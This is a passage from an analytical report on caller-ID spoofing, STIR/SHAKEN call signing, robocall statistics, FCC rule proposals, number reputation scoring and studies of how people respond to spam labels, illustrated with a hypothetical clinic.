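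Sidecar would reuse the existing database operators, but they would have to switch to the new protocol, and each side of the old link would still need a participating company. The same token would arrive at the far end, so a careless carrier's incorrect A attestation would arrive unchanged.

### Asking the caller to prove it

*Spoofing Against Spoofing* describes a system without certificates, called Caller ID Verification, which automates the advice to hang up and call the number back. The recipient's phone sends a challenge to the number on the screen, and the caller's phone has to answer it. A fraudster who displays a bank's number cannot answer, because the challenge goes to the bank. The exchange deliberately uses number spoofing, along with keypad tones, which both old and new networks can carry. The researchers built working versions for landline, mobile and internet phones by changing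 only the software at the user's end, with an add-on box for the landline.

This gives the recipient direct evidence that the caller controls the number, whereas an A gives her only a carrier's assertion. The scammer with a rented number would still pass, because he does control it. Both phones need the software, and each check requires extra signalling during call setup. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot intercept calls, so it does not cover criminals who have taken over a victim's number by SIM swapping (persuading a carrier to move the number to a new SIM card). Honest substitution would also become harder. A doctor who shows the hospital's number from her own mobile does not control the hospital's line, so its switchboard would have to answer the challenge for her.

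*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) authenticates the caller through the sound of the call, which gets through whatever signalling the networks use. The two parties agree on a secret key beforehand, for example when a customer registers with a bank. Once the recipient answers, software on the two phones hides data in the speech as a faint watermark, one bit every 40 milliseconds. The phones then exchange four short messages in which the caller's phone computes a code that depends on the key. The recipient's phone does the same calculation and compares the results.

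At 25 bits a second, a minute of speech can carry about two lines of text, and the channel is noisy. Rabhi and colleagues report that on clean speech at the strongest setting, the decoder got 98% of individual bits right, but only 67% of whole strings of bits. With error correction and up to three retransmissions, the full procedure succeeded 99.2% of the time on clean audio and over 95% with common kinds of distortion. No attacker without the key succeeded in their tests. The procedure took 63 seconds on average.

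CallShield is the only one of these designs that gives evidence of who is calling. An impostor with a perfect imitation of a relative's voice would still fail without the key. However, the result comes about a minute after the recipient picks up, so it cannot stop the phone from ringing, and a persuasive fraudster could do harm before then. Each pair of callers also needs a key in advance. A bank could issue one with each new account, but a hospital ward calling a patient's brother for the first time would not have one, so he would have no way to tell its call from a fake.

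## What call signing has changed

CallShield and the other alternatives are still prototypes, but American phone companies have had to sign calls since June 2021. The FCC treats signing as a tool against illegal robocalls, so after five years we might hope for fewer of them. A signature can help only if it reaches the company that delivers the call, and nearly half of calls still arrive without one.

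### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed that month, the highest share in a monthly series that goes back to April 2021. TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, and its figures cover calls that hundreds of phone companies using its products received from other phone companies.

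The series fluctuates considerably. TransNexus reported 49% for October 2024 and 38% for September 2025 in comments that the FCC later quoted, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) gives 42.7%. A 12-point rise between March and August is very fast for an industry that replaces its equipment slowly. Some of it may reflect changes in TransNexus' customer base.

TNS, one of the analytics firms that score calls for the large carriers, counts differently. TNS (2026) reports that 85% of traffic between the seven largest carriers carried a valid signature in 2025, mostly with an A, compared with 17.5% for smaller carriers. According to TNS's breakdown, the 85% covers only wireless and landline calls, while the 17.5% also includes internet calls. Including internet calls lowers the large carriers' figure to 79%, still more than four times the figure for smaller carriers. TNS sells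 the scoring and blocking software that it recommends as the next step, so it has a commercial reason to stress the limits of signing.

The gap between the largest carriers and the rest has hardly closed. TNS (2024) reported that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2023. For the first half of 2026, TNS (2026) again reports about 85% for them and about 20% for the rest, and attributes the gap to the cost to small companies of replacing older switches. Whether a call arrives signed therefore depends much more on which companies carry it than on who is calling.

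### What the grade says about a call

TransNexus also publishes how many signed calls its customers' software identified as robocalls. In August 2026, robocalls were about five times as common among C-signed calls as among A-signed ones. This difference appears to support the grading system, although far more calls carry an A.

| Grade | Share of all calls received | Robocalls as a share of calls with that grade | Robocalls per 100 calls received |
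|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 0.54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 0.22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 0.62 |

The first percentage column is a share of all calls received, signed or unsigned, and the second is a share of only the calls with that grade. Multiplying the two gives the last column. Out of every 100 calls received, the A and C groups contained almost the same number of robocalls.

A filter that accepted every call graded A would therefore let through about two-fifths of the graded robocalls. Blocking every call graded C would be worse, because for every 100 calls it would stop 0.62 robocalls and 7.4 other calls, or about 12 other calls for each robocall. Some of the blocked robocalls would also be legal and wanted.

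In the August figures, the shares for the three grades add up to 47.5%, but TransNexus says 54.8% of calls arrived signed and does not explain the other 7.3 points. It also gives a robocall rate of 3.2% for "all calls" without saying whether that includes unsigned ones. If it does, the calls with no stated grade had a robocall rate of about 3.5%, less than half the rate for calls with a C, and a missing signature would be a weaker warning sign than a C. If "all calls" means signed calls only, the figures don't include a robocall rate for unsigned ones.

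TransNexus also ranks signing companies by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. In August the ten worst gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, which matches the share of As among all calls with a stated grade (33.8 out of 47.5). They gave a C to 27% of their calls and a B to few. In March they had given an A to 89.8%.

The company's identity is more informative than the grade. Of the C-signed calls from these ten companies, 69% were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of all C-signed calls. Part of that difference arises because TransNexus chose the ten for their high robocall rates. Knowing the company helps a filter only if companies with high robocall rates one month still have them the next.

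### Grades that are too high

An A is wrong by definition for a call from an unassigned number, so these calls are the clearest test of whether companies grade honestly. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%. Elsewhere, TNS gives a figure of "up to 13%" for 2025 and roughly 1.6% for the first half of 2026. TNS does not say whether grading improved greatly or whether it calculated the percentages from different totals.

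TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 had an A grade. The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and told the FCC that more than half had an A or a B. Combining the two grades may make call signing look less accurate than it is, because a B on a spoofed call can be correct.

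Numeracle's figure that 48% of illegal calls carry an A is even weaker evidence of misgrading, because an A is the correct grade for an illegal call from a properly rented number. The National Consumer Law Center and two other groups raised the problem of rented numbers in joint comments (NCLC 2026). Callers can also get real numbers through a SIM farm, a bank of SIM cards that makes calls from abroad look local. TNS estimates that more than 15% of calls tagged as spam came from SIM farms.

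The FCC's May 2026 proposal says in one paragraph that the primary cause of inflated grades is a lack of specific rules on how a company may satisfy each grade, and in the next that the main driver is the presence of "bad actor providers". Clearer rules would help a careless company grade correctly but would do little about one that inflates grades on purpose.

### Has signing failed?

Altwlkany and colleagues write that call signing has, "frankly, not been effective". They base this on two studies by Prasad's research group at North Carolina State University. The first, *Diving into Robocall Content with SnorCall* (2023), drew on 232,723 robocalls collected over 23 months. According to Altwlkany and colleagues, it explains that signing cannot fully authenticate calls that start abroad or pass through an older circuit. The second, *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (2025),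 used about 3 million calls and found that robocallers had adapted to signing. However, its main finding was that robocalls were declining at the time, which makes it odd evidence for the claim that signing failed to reduce them.

National counts of scam and telemarketing robocalls rose by about a sixth in 2025, more than four years after signing became compulsory, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Spoofing complaints to the FCC were still falling in 2024, when most other categories had started to rise again. This is what one would expect if signing had made false numbers less useful and callers had switched to rented ones, but it is weak evidence because people who complain often cannot tell whether a number was false. Still, a change in callers' methods fits the record better than a large fall in bad calls or no effect.

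The FCC's first three-yearly report to Congress on call signing, in 2022, found the framework effective as designed, provided that companies apply the standards properly, as the FCC later summarised it. The report considered only whether signing could authenticate a caller ID, a test it could pass even if the number of illegal calls doubled. According to Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), the FCC then asked whether its second report should also consider the effect on illegally spoofed calls, or on all illegal robocalls.

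The second report came out in December 2025. The FCC's May 2026 proposal cites it as acknowledging the problem of improper grades, and as evidence that phone companies feed the grades into their analytics engines, where a wrong grade can cause a call to be wrongly blocked or labeled.

TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises the comments that thirteen filers sent for that report. Eight complained about older network links that lose the signature, and five about improper A attestations. The summary contains no estimate of how many bad calls signing had prevented. T-Mobile reported spoofed calls with an A attestation and trouble with forwarded calls, which need a second token to record why the number called has changed.

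Defenders of signing mostly argue that it helps in other ways. The Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet-calling companies, said that starting a traceback with the company that signed the call could save a lot of time. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. In the remaining third or so, investigators would still have to follow the call link by link. A signature is also of limited use as a starting point if it never reached the far end of the call. TransNexus argues that some companies choose older links because signatures get lost on them, which lets the companies "launder" their identity from their calls.

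ZipDX also proposed that terminating providers score the companies that sign calls, using each company's record to estimate whether the recipient will want a call. The August figures suggest that this could work better than relying on grades. It is less clear whether the industry makes much use of signatures in scoring. Numeracle commented that analytics engines frequently ignore signing data, which is hard to reconcile with the FCC's account.

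### What the FCC proposed in 2026

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the three grades and their conditions into its own rules. It would specify what evidence links a customer to a number, which each company now decides for itself, and would forbid companies from knowingly grading a call too high or too low. The starting fine would be $1,000 per call, or almost $4 million for a case like Lingo Telecom's 3,978 fake Biden calls.

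Another proposal would have the reseller that deals directly with the end user choose the grade, even when a wholesaler places the call on the network and signs it. The company that knows the caller best would then make the decision, but the wholesaler could have to sign calls with an A for a caller it knows nothing about. The FCC asks whether that concern is valid.

The agency also asks whether stricter grading would justify a ban on blocking or labelling A-signed calls. Such a ban would protect the clinic's reminders, but it would equally protect the scammer with a rented number. Better grading cannot prevent this, because the scammer's calls are correctly graded A.

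Another proposal would bar companies from deliberately sending a call over a link that drops the signature when they could have used one that keeps it. In support, the FCC cites a fall from 49% to 38% in TransNexus's figure for the share of calls that arrive signed, and suggests that the problem may be getting worse. By August, with no ban in force, that share had reached a record high. This weakens the FCC's use of the trend to support a ban, though 45% of calls still arrived unsigned.

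Proving that a company meant to lose the signature would be hard. Phone companies often choose routes automatically by price, and the cheapest may happen to use older equipment. The FCC asks whether it should drop the requirement of intent and hold companies responsible for the lost signature itself. It also worries that a dishonest company could respond by giving up all its modern connections, so that it never has a better route available.

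The proposal with the most direct effect on callers would require intermediate and terminating providers to block unsigned SIP calls that show a US number. It would exempt emergency and other public safety calls, as well as calls that a gateway provider receives from abroad. The FCC reasons that every company must already sign calls on the internet-based parts of its network, so an unsigned SIP call is "presumptively unlawful". It asks for examples of legitimate calls that the rule would stop.

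### A rural carrier that cannot sign

Suppose the clinic is in a remote valley, and its phone company still uses an old switch that cannot handle SIP. The company assigned the clinic its number and has billed it for 20 years. It knows everything needed to give the clinic's calls an A attestation, but its equipment cannot attach one.

The TRACED Act requires signing only on internet-based networks. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) notes that the exemption for older technology comes from the statute itself, unlike the hardship exemptions that the agency granted and reviews each year. The proposed blocking rule also exempts calls handed over in the older format.

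The clinic's reminder would therefore get through, but with a lower grade than it deserves. The first intermediate provider to pass it on as a SIP call would have to sign it, but only with a C. If the call then crossed another old link, it would lose that signature too, and the next intermediate provider would sign it again. Any filter that counts a C against the caller would treat the clinic as an unknown caller, even though its carrier has known it for 20 years.

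The FCC argues that a C grade is better than no signature, partly because it would help locate the gaps in the network. That may be right for traceback, but it is doubtful for the clinic, since on one reading of TransNexus's figures a call with no grade looks less suspicious than a call with a C.

Blocking becomes a danger if the rural company starts handing over calls in SIP before it can sign them. Once it uses SIP, it has to sign its calls or pay a specialist to do so. If it installs the new switch in March and gets its certificate in May, it would be breaking the rules for two months, and the next company on the route would have to block all ordinary outgoing calls from the rural company's customers during that time.

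Exempting old equipment also leaves an opening for fraud. A dishonest provider can hand over its calls in the older format and receive the same C attestation as the rural company. The next carrier may have trouble telling a company that cannot afford a new switch from one that chooses not to buy one. The FCC hopes that its separate rules requiring providers to vet upstream companies will help.

Out-of-band signing would treat the clinic more fairly, because its carrier could send an A over the internet while the call travelled through the old switch. The FCC proposed in 2025 to require authentication methods for non-IP networks, and that proceeding was still open in May 2026. Commenters on the triennial report mostly wanted to get rid of the old links instead. The Voice on the Net Coalition suggested a deadline of the end of 2028 or two years after new rules take effect, whichever is later.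 NTCA, which represents rural carriers, asked for clear rules on how companies connect their internet-based networks. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, two trade groups, pointed out that the gap also distorts competition, since the largest carriers can pass signatures to one another while smaller ones cannot offer their customers the same protection.

### What other countries chose

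Altwlkany and colleagues report that Canada's regulator also told phone companies to implement STIR/SHAKEN, starting on 30 November 2021, five months after the main US deadline. The Canadian Secure Token Governance Authority governs Canada's credentials, so a Canadian signature is not automatically valid in the United States, even though both countries use the same standard. ATIS is working on a scheme for verifying calls across borders. The FCC asks whether American regulators would have the power to deal with foreign companies that misuse the scheme, and whether gateway providers should refuse foreign signatures until one exists.

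China adopted its own national caller-identification standard, which took effect in November 2024. Altwlkany and colleagues describe it as an alternative to STIR/SHAKEN. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* had given reasons to expect such a split.

Phone companies can also tackle false numbers without signing. Since November 2025, Italian operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million calls a day that display Italian numbers but come from abroad. The check relies on where a call entered the country, so it needs no certificate from the caller's phone company. Operators still need some way to recognise Italians calling home from their own mobiles on holiday. O2, which Altwlkany and colleagues call the United Kingdom's largest telecoms company, uses AI-based detection software that flags more than 50 million suspected scam and spam calls a month without relying on signatures.

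A border filter like Italy's would probably achieve less in the United States. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that most illegal calls there start inside the country, because the callers set up American phone companies to place them. Once someone answers, a second internet call connects the victim to a scammer overseas. The filter would have no incoming call with a false American number to reject, and the company that places the first call can sign it.

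## How a phone number gets a bad reputation

Signatures give the patient's phone company little evidence about whether she wants a call, so the company also considers how the displayed number has been used. An analytics engine collects that history and turns it into a score, which helps the company decide whether to block the call, label it or let it ring. TNS says in *Industry-Leading Solution* that its engine, Call Guardian, analyses more than 1.5 billion call events a day from over 500 operators and holds reputations for 1.9 billion numbers.

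The exact formulas are trade secrets. In a May 2026 letter, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked AT&T's chief executive which factors the company uses to identify spam calls. Outsiders know more about the inputs than about their weights, because the FCC has published examples of the inputs and the analytics firms advise businesses on how to avoid being labeled.

### What goes into a score

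Engines measure how many people a number calls and how quickly. In Halladay (2022), *How Do Phones Identify Potential Spam Calls?*, Mike Rudolph of YouMail gives the example of an unfamiliar number that makes 50,000 calls at 9 a.m. on a Monday. A burst like that suggests indiscriminate automatic dialling, but a school announcing a snow closure also produces one. The FCC's examples, printed in the Federal Register (2019), include sequential dialling, in which a machine calls a range of numbers in order. This is better evidence of spam, because the parents on a school's list rarely have consecutive numbers.

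Short calls suggest that people hung up. First Orion warns businesses that a number whose calls consistently last less than 15 seconds will be flagged, but a recorded reminder may take only ten seconds to play. Hiya says in *Caller reputation and spam label help* that it grades numbers partly on whether people stay on the line, and concedes that appointment reminders will naturally do worse on this measure. According to Commsrisk's *Plenty of Call Blocking Apps, but Few Inter-Telco Calls Authenticated by STIR/SHAKEN*, a credit union trade group told the FCC that many short calls from a toll-free number could trigger blocking, although credit unions may send fraud warnings this way.

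The answer rate is a stand-in for whether people expect the call. However, Hiya's *Caller Reputation* reports that 80% of unidentified calls go unanswered, so an honest caller whose name doesn't appear on the screen starts with a low answer rate. The FCC's list includes a related measure, the share of call attempts that are completed, which also falls when many of the numbers dialed are disconnected, as they might be for a clinic with old patient records.

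Complaints and blocks are the closest thing to direct evidence that people did not want a call. Hiya says they are usually among the strongest indicators, and First Orion says engines register even a handful of blocks or reports against a number. But people also report lawful debt collectors, pollsters and charities. First Orion's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Spam Tag Remediation* attributes most negative tags to nuisance calls and far fewer to fraud. A bad score is therefore mainly an estimate that people don't want calls from that number, and is much weaker evidence that the calls are illegal.

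A call to a decoy number suggests that the caller is dialling at random or from a bad list. The evidence is strongest if nobody has ever held the number, because the call cannot have been meant for a previous holder. Sahin and Francillon, in *On the Effectiveness of the National Do-Not-Call Registries*, monitored 800 such numbers in eight European countries over three years, and no telemarketer who called them could have had consent.

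Call-screening companies use a number's age as a proxy for whether the caller has something to hide. Hiya treats a number with little or no history as a possible sign that a business is changing numbers to escape its labels. A new clinic's number also lacks history, although Hiya says even a handful of calls makes a difference. First Orion lists sudden activity on a dormant number as a risk, which would count against a school's emergency line.

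First Orion says that networks are immediately suspicious of a call without an A attestation. Networks use the grade as a stand-in for the caller's right to the number, which hurts honest callers such as the rural clinic and the bank's outside call centre. Signed calls can also be labelled as spam. Commsrisk's *Are Big US Robocall Analytics Firms Wrongly Labeling Legitimate Calls as Spam?* reported that Unified Office, a small internet phone company that serves restaurants and car dealers, told the FCC that some of its calls arrived marked "spam risk" even though it signed them all.

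Only services that can analyse audio, such as YouMail's app, can use a call's content. Halladay says that YouMail turns a call's sound into an image of its frequencies and measures how closely this matches the images of known scams. This lets it recognise a recording even when the caller switches numbers. Rudolph says that YouMail also treats some statements as proof of fraud, such as a caller's claim to be from the US tax authority. A similar rule for callers who claim to be from a bank would also catch banks' genuine fraud alerts.

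### Why networks disagree about the same number

The carriers' partnerships seem to have changed little since 2020. Hiya's help page lists AT&T, Samsung and the British operator Virgin Media O2 as users of its labels, and First Orion's *Spam vs. Scam* says that T-Mobile uses First Orion's analytics. The 2026 evidence that Verizon uses TNS is weaker because it comes from a blog by CallSphere, a vendor that advises companies on automated calling. CallSphere also says that Hiya, First Orion and TNS do not share scores.

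Each engine gets its data mostly from calls on the networks it serves and from those networks' customers. A clinic that has made ten thousand calls to Verizon customers and forty to AT&T customers has a long record with the firm that serves Verizon and almost none with the firm that serves AT&T. The firms also choose their own thresholds, so identical records could lead to different labels. Hiya scores each call separately, using historical and real-time data, and warns that calls from a single number may not all get the same label.

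When Keith Buell, a lawyer at Numeracle, got a call about returning Verizon cable equipment, his T-Mobile phone displayed "Scam Likely". The caller was a genuine Verizon contractor. Buell checked the number with his company's software and found that Verizon was also labelling it as potential spam, but AT&T was not labelling it. Commsrisk's *T‑Mobile Gives Legitimate Business 'Runaround' over Scam Call Label*, which reports the case, notes that Numeracle makes its money from correcting labels.

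In an older test by the research firm Mind Commerce, Verizon's service identified 98% of spoofed numbers, compared with 64% for T-Mobile's and 60% for AT&T's, according to RCR Wireless. A spoofed call that one network catches can therefore get through on another. Fixing wrong labels is also piecemeal. When Unified Office registered its customers' numbers with First Orion, only some of the labels disappeared.

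### Testing a blacklist

The analytics firms' engines are closed to outsiders, so Pandit, Perdisci and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Measuring the Effectiveness of Telephony Blacklists*, built their own lists of bad numbers. They used data from the first half of 2016: 1.56 million complaints to the FTC, about 600,000 comments on websites where people discuss nuisance calls, records of more than a million calls to decoy numbers, and 19,090 recordings of such calls. They built each list from at least a month of data, tested it on the next day's data, then added that day's data and repeated the process.

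For the decoy records they first dropped any number that had not made more than five calls to more than three decoys, since it might have been a misdial. They scored the rest with a simple formula:

score = 0.1 × calls made + 0.2 × different decoys called

A number that called 100 decoys once each would score 30, while one that called four decoys 25 times each would score 10.8. The formula gives more weight to the number of decoys called than to repeat calls because spammers usually call as many people as possible.

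The researchers then had to choose a cut-off without a reliable sample of honest callers. They treated numbers that had both called the decoys and drawn complaints as confirmed spam, and set the cut-off so that the list would include 99% of them. On average, the resulting list would have blocked just over 55% of the next day's calls to the decoys. It could not do much better, because at least 40% of the numbers that called each day had never called before.

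To check their labels, Pandit and colleagues looked up 12,500 of their numbers in two commercial services. YouMail labelled 2.4% of them as spam and Truecaller labelled 38%. Truecaller seemed to label a number after a single user's report, and YouMail after a single complaint to the FTC. Fewer people file FTC complaints, which may explain much of the difference. The lists contained 87% of the numbers that YouMail flagged, but both drew on the same FTC complaints, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems.

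The team also checked the lists for about 100,000 business numbers from the Yellow Pages directory. Only ten appeared, a false positive rate of 0.01%. They included numbers for medical centres, plumbers and locksmiths, and all ten had drawn complaints online, possibly because spammers had spoofed them. The 0.01% rate probably understates the risk for a clinic today. Businesses advertise the numbers they want customers to call, but their automated reminders may come from other numbers. A list based on decoys and complaints is also unlikely to include a clinic that calls only its own patients, whereas a carrier's engine scores those calls too.

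### What newer detectors learn from

Much research on telecom fraud still relies on call records, according to the review in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026), a paper on detecting scams from speech. Some newer systems arrange the records as a graph, with accounts as points and the calls or transactions between them as lines. A detector can then use an account's pattern of connections as well as its call count.

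*Beyond Sparse Supervision* (2026) trains a graph detector that needs few labelled examples. One of its datasets covers about 11 months of activity at a telecom company. The fraud labels came from the company's own risk-control system and from manual checks, and every account not verified as fraudulent counted as negative. A high score on such data therefore partly measures agreement with the existing system. If that system wrongly flagged an honest caller and the manual check missed the error, a new detector would be marked correct for repeating it, and it would be marked wrong for catching a fraudster the company had overlooked.

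*TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026) avoids doubtful labels by generating the calls. Its software turns summaries of real fraud cases into Chinese-language audio, so the researchers know from the start which calls are fraudulent. They publish a fixed set of 900 calls for each month, with 600 fraudulent calls and 300 lawful ones on similar subjects. Later sets can include new scams without changing the earlier sets, so earlier results remain comparable.

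Fraud is far more common in the test set than on a real network, so a detector that does well on the set could still flag mostly lawful calls in practice. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 5% of lawful ones. On the 900 test calls, it would raise 570 correct alarms and 15 false ones. On 10,000 calls of which 100 were fraudulent, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five out of six flagged calls would be lawful. The lawful test calls are deliberately hard, so the detector might make fewer mistakes on ordinary conversations, but it would have to make far fewer to be usable.

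Another approach is to track calls to phone numbers whose exposure to marketers is known. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) counted calls to recipient profiles associated with websites that collect sales leads. The 20 most-called profiles each received between 120 and 660 calls in 60 days, and some of them received most of their calls in the first week. This is good evidence of where the calls came from, but it doesn't show which were illegal, since people who fill in forms on these websites may also agree to be called.

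### How a label can keep itself in place

TNS tells businesses that answer rates decline when their calls carry a spam label, and that customers may ignore or block the number. Hiya counts unanswered calls and blocks against a number when it grades it, so a wrong label can produce the evidence that appears to justify it.

Suppose patients normally answer 30% of a clinic's calls, and an engine labels any number whose answer rate falls below 20%. One week, an outdated contact list lowers the clinic's rate to 18%, and the engine labels its number. If the label halves the number of people who answer, the rate will be 15% instead of 30% after the clinic corrects its list, so the label will stay. The clinic may also redial patients who didn't answer, which increases its call volume and could make its score worse.

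Real engines combine several inputs, so the effect is probably less mechanical than this. A label might reduce complaints, because people who ignore a call have less reason to report it. An engine could also correct for the effect by giving less weight to unanswered calls it labelled, but Hiya does not mention doing this in its explanation of the grades.

The firms have published evidence for separate parts of the loop. Hiya describes a case in which many people blocked and reported a caller on 5 August, and the carrier labelled more of that caller's calls the next day. CallSphere claims that a single label cuts answer rates by 60% to 80% overnight, but offers no data. A First Orion sales case study reports that Pacific Debt Relief, a debt settlement company, made 20% to 30% more successful connections after using First Orion's monitoring service and getting rid of its spam tags, but the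 study had no comparison group.

None of these figures measures the whole loop, because none shows how much of a number's decline the label caused. A carrier could measure this by withholding labels from a random half of the suspicious numbers and comparing their later answer rates and scores with those of the other half. Outsiders cannot run this experiment because they don't control the labels.

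### Numbers that last 78 minutes

Scammers can avoid a bad reputation by abandoning a number before it gets one. Yandex, a Russian technology company that runs a caller ID app, says scammers use a number for an average of 78 minutes (*На iPhone появилась новая защита от мошеннических звонков*, in the newspaper Российская газета, October 2026). The app used to store its list of bad numbers on the iPhone and update it about every four hours. It now checks each incoming call against an online database, and Yandex says preparing new information for that database takes up to 10 minutes on average.

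If every number lasted exactly 78 minutes, about two-thirds would be out of use before the next four-hourly update, even if Yandex had identified them on their first call. With a 10-minute delay, the list could cover the last 68 minutes of a number's use, minus the time needed to identify it. Identification time matters more as updates get faster, because an engine still needs some calls or complaints to identify a number. Pandit and colleagues pointed out that scammers can also spread their calls over more numbers to keep each one below the threshold.

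Engines respond by treating new numbers as suspect, which also affects honest callers. The number of a clinic that opened last week has as little history as one a scammer rented this morning. First Orion warns that a business can inherit a bad reputation from a number's previous owner, so the clinic's record may even be worse. When a scammer drops a number after an hour, the complaints stay attached to it, and someone else may later receive that number.

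An engine can reduce this problem by discarding old evidence. When Pandit and colleagues removed numbers that had not appeared for 10, 15 or 30 days from a list based on online complaints, the list's blocking rate fell by about 1% to 15%, depending on the period. This helps the next owner of a number but does little for an honest caller still using it, because each new complaint keeps the number on the list for another full period. If a scammer spoofs the clinic's number, complaints about the scammer's calls also count against the clinic.

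Hiya has tried to make changing numbers less useful by scoring a business on its history across all the numbers it owns. GSMA's *Hiya sets out to take down spam industry* compares this to the work of a credit agency. An established hospital could then open a new line that carries its existing reputation, though one department's careless calling might also damage the reputation of the others. The method depends on knowing who owns each number, so it should work better against persistent telemarketers than against scammers who use spoofed numbers or false names.

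A new clinic has no history under any number. An older clinic whose number is wrongly labelled can keep the number while it tries to get the label corrected. If it switches numbers, it looks like a caller trying to escape a bad record, and patients who saved the old number will no longer recognise its calls.

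## Blocking, labelling and questioning the caller

How much a wrong score harms the clinic depends on what the phone company or the handset does with it. Either one can stop the call, send it to voicemail, or let it ring with a warning. The handset can also ask the caller for a reason, or connect the call and warn the patient while she is talking. Each of these actions takes less away from the patient than the one before, and each leaves a different person able to notice a mistake.

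### From a silent block to a warning during the call

| Act | What the patient still gets | Does she learn that the filter acted? | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent block | Nothing | Only if the clinic reaches her some other way | The phone company, if the clinic finds out and complains |
| Diversion to voicemail | A message, if the caller leaves one | Yes, if she checks | The patient, perhaps hours later |
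| Warning label | A ringing phone with a warning on it | Yes, at once | The patient, while the phone rings |
| Questioning the caller | The caller's own explanation | Usually, from a notification or transcript | The caller, by answering, and then the patient |
| Warning during the call | The whole conversation | Yes | The patient, with the caller still on the line |

Diverting the call does the clinic little harm if its software leaves a message about Thursday's appointment, but diversion does much more harm when a hospital ward needs a relative's decision within the hour.

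When one company labels a call as spam, another may silence it. An iPhone with the spam filter turned on silences any call that the carrier flags as potential spam, sends it to voicemail and moves it to a separate list, according to Australian Apple News' *Stop scam calls on your iPhone without missing important unknown callers* (2026). The patient therefore doesn't hear the clinic's call, but if she finds it in the spam list, she can tap "Mark as Known" to keep the clinic's later calls out of the list. That fixes the problem on her phone, but presumably not on anyone else's.

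### What people do when they see a label

A label seems harmless compared with a block, because the phone still rings and the patient decides whether to answer. Sherman, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Going to Answer That?*, tested how people make that decision. They recruited 34 people aged 20 to 32 through a university and asked each for the numbers of two people they regularly talked to. A research phone displayed mock calls from those two contacts and from four strangers, and the participants accepted or declined each one. Every participant saw every combination of caller and screen design six times, which produced 6,120 decisions.

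| What the screen showed | Calls accepted from known numbers | Calls accepted from unknown numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 100% | 35% |
| "Authenticated Call" on a blue background | 100% | 42% |
| Spam warning on a yellow-to-red background, with the caller's name | 65% | 5% |
| Spam warning in a red bar, without the name | 34% | 3% |

The drop in answered calls from strangers is the label's intended effect, but the drop for known numbers is harder to interpret. Sherman and colleagues treated these as calls from a scammer spoofing a friend's number, so they counted each refusal as a success. But the screen would look the same if the friend were really calling and the analytics engine had mislabelled the call. In that case, the label would cause participants to miss between a third and two-thirds of the calls from people they otherwise always answered.

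Participants decided quickly, taking an average of 2.5 seconds per call in the first of three rounds and 1.5 seconds in the last. They also began to discount the warnings. With the red bar, acceptance of calls from one of the known numbers rose from 25% to 44% over the three rounds, and from 29% to 41% for the other. One participant started answering after realising that some of the labelled calls "were from my friends". The researchers attributed this to the lack of any penalty for answering a spoofed call. People whose friends' real calls are wrongly labelled might also learn to ignore the warnings, which would help a scammer who spoofs a friend's number.

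The participants were young people in a laboratory who had nothing to lose by declining a call. A parent waiting for news from a hospital would probably take more risks. Even so, the effect is so large that it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a label only supplies information. With the red bar, the share of calls answered across all six numbers fell from 56% to 13%. The paper's headline figure of a 43% fall is in percentage points, and the relative fall is more than three-quarters.

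### Labels that are often wrong

We might expect people to stop obeying a label that is wrong half the time. Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues looked for this effect in *I used to live in Florida* (2024), using interviews, a call diary and a survey.

Researchers interviewed 17 people, about half of them visually impaired, and asked them to draw or describe the warnings they would like. Some thought caller ID and spam detection were separate systems, and did not understand why a phone would flag a number it also recognised. People who think this way tend to trust the displayed name over the warning.

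For the diary, 27 people installed an app that imitated incoming calls for two weeks. Each was due to receive 36 calls, half from saved contacts, and after each response the app revealed whether the call had been spam. The researchers made the label "Potential Spam" wrong half the time and the label "Spam" always right. Participants answered 24% of the calls without a label, 13% of those marked "Potential Spam", 9% of those marked "Spam" and 40% of those marked "Verified Caller ID". The difference between the two spam labels was not statistically significant, even though "Potential Spam" was much less reliable.

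The researchers also found no statistically significant change between people's first and last calls. With only 27 participants, though, they could easily have missed one. The number of people who answered at least one "Potential Spam" call fell from eight in the first set to three in the last, a drop that might have been significant in a larger group. The diary is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect, though it is better evidence that there wasn't a large one.

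The survey's 143 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They looked at pictures of incoming calls, imagined that they were friends with the people named or worked for the businesses, and said how they would respond. The researchers then told them how accurate each label was and asked again. For a "Potential Spam" call with no name, the share who said they would answer was 14% both before and after they learned that the label was sometimes wrong, but the share who thought the call was extremely likely to be spam fell from 41% to 27%.

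The exception was the "Potential Spam" screen that also showed the caller's name, where the share who would answer rose from 21% to 35% after people learned about the errors. Perhaps people can act on their doubts about a label only if the screen gives them other information about the caller. A patient who knows that labels are unreliable may still not answer the clinic's call unless she can see who is calling.

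Munyaka and colleagues recommend removing the name from calls labelled as spam, because names make people more likely to answer. In the survey, adding the name to the "Spam" screen raised the share who would answer from 9% to 25%. Removing it would help against a scammer who shows a bank's name, but it would also hide the one detail that could help a patient see that the label is wrong. Whether to remove it therefore depends on how many labelled calls are legitimate. They also recommend that phones should show "Spam" only when detection is nearly certain, and "Potential Spam" otherwise, which does not have this drawback.

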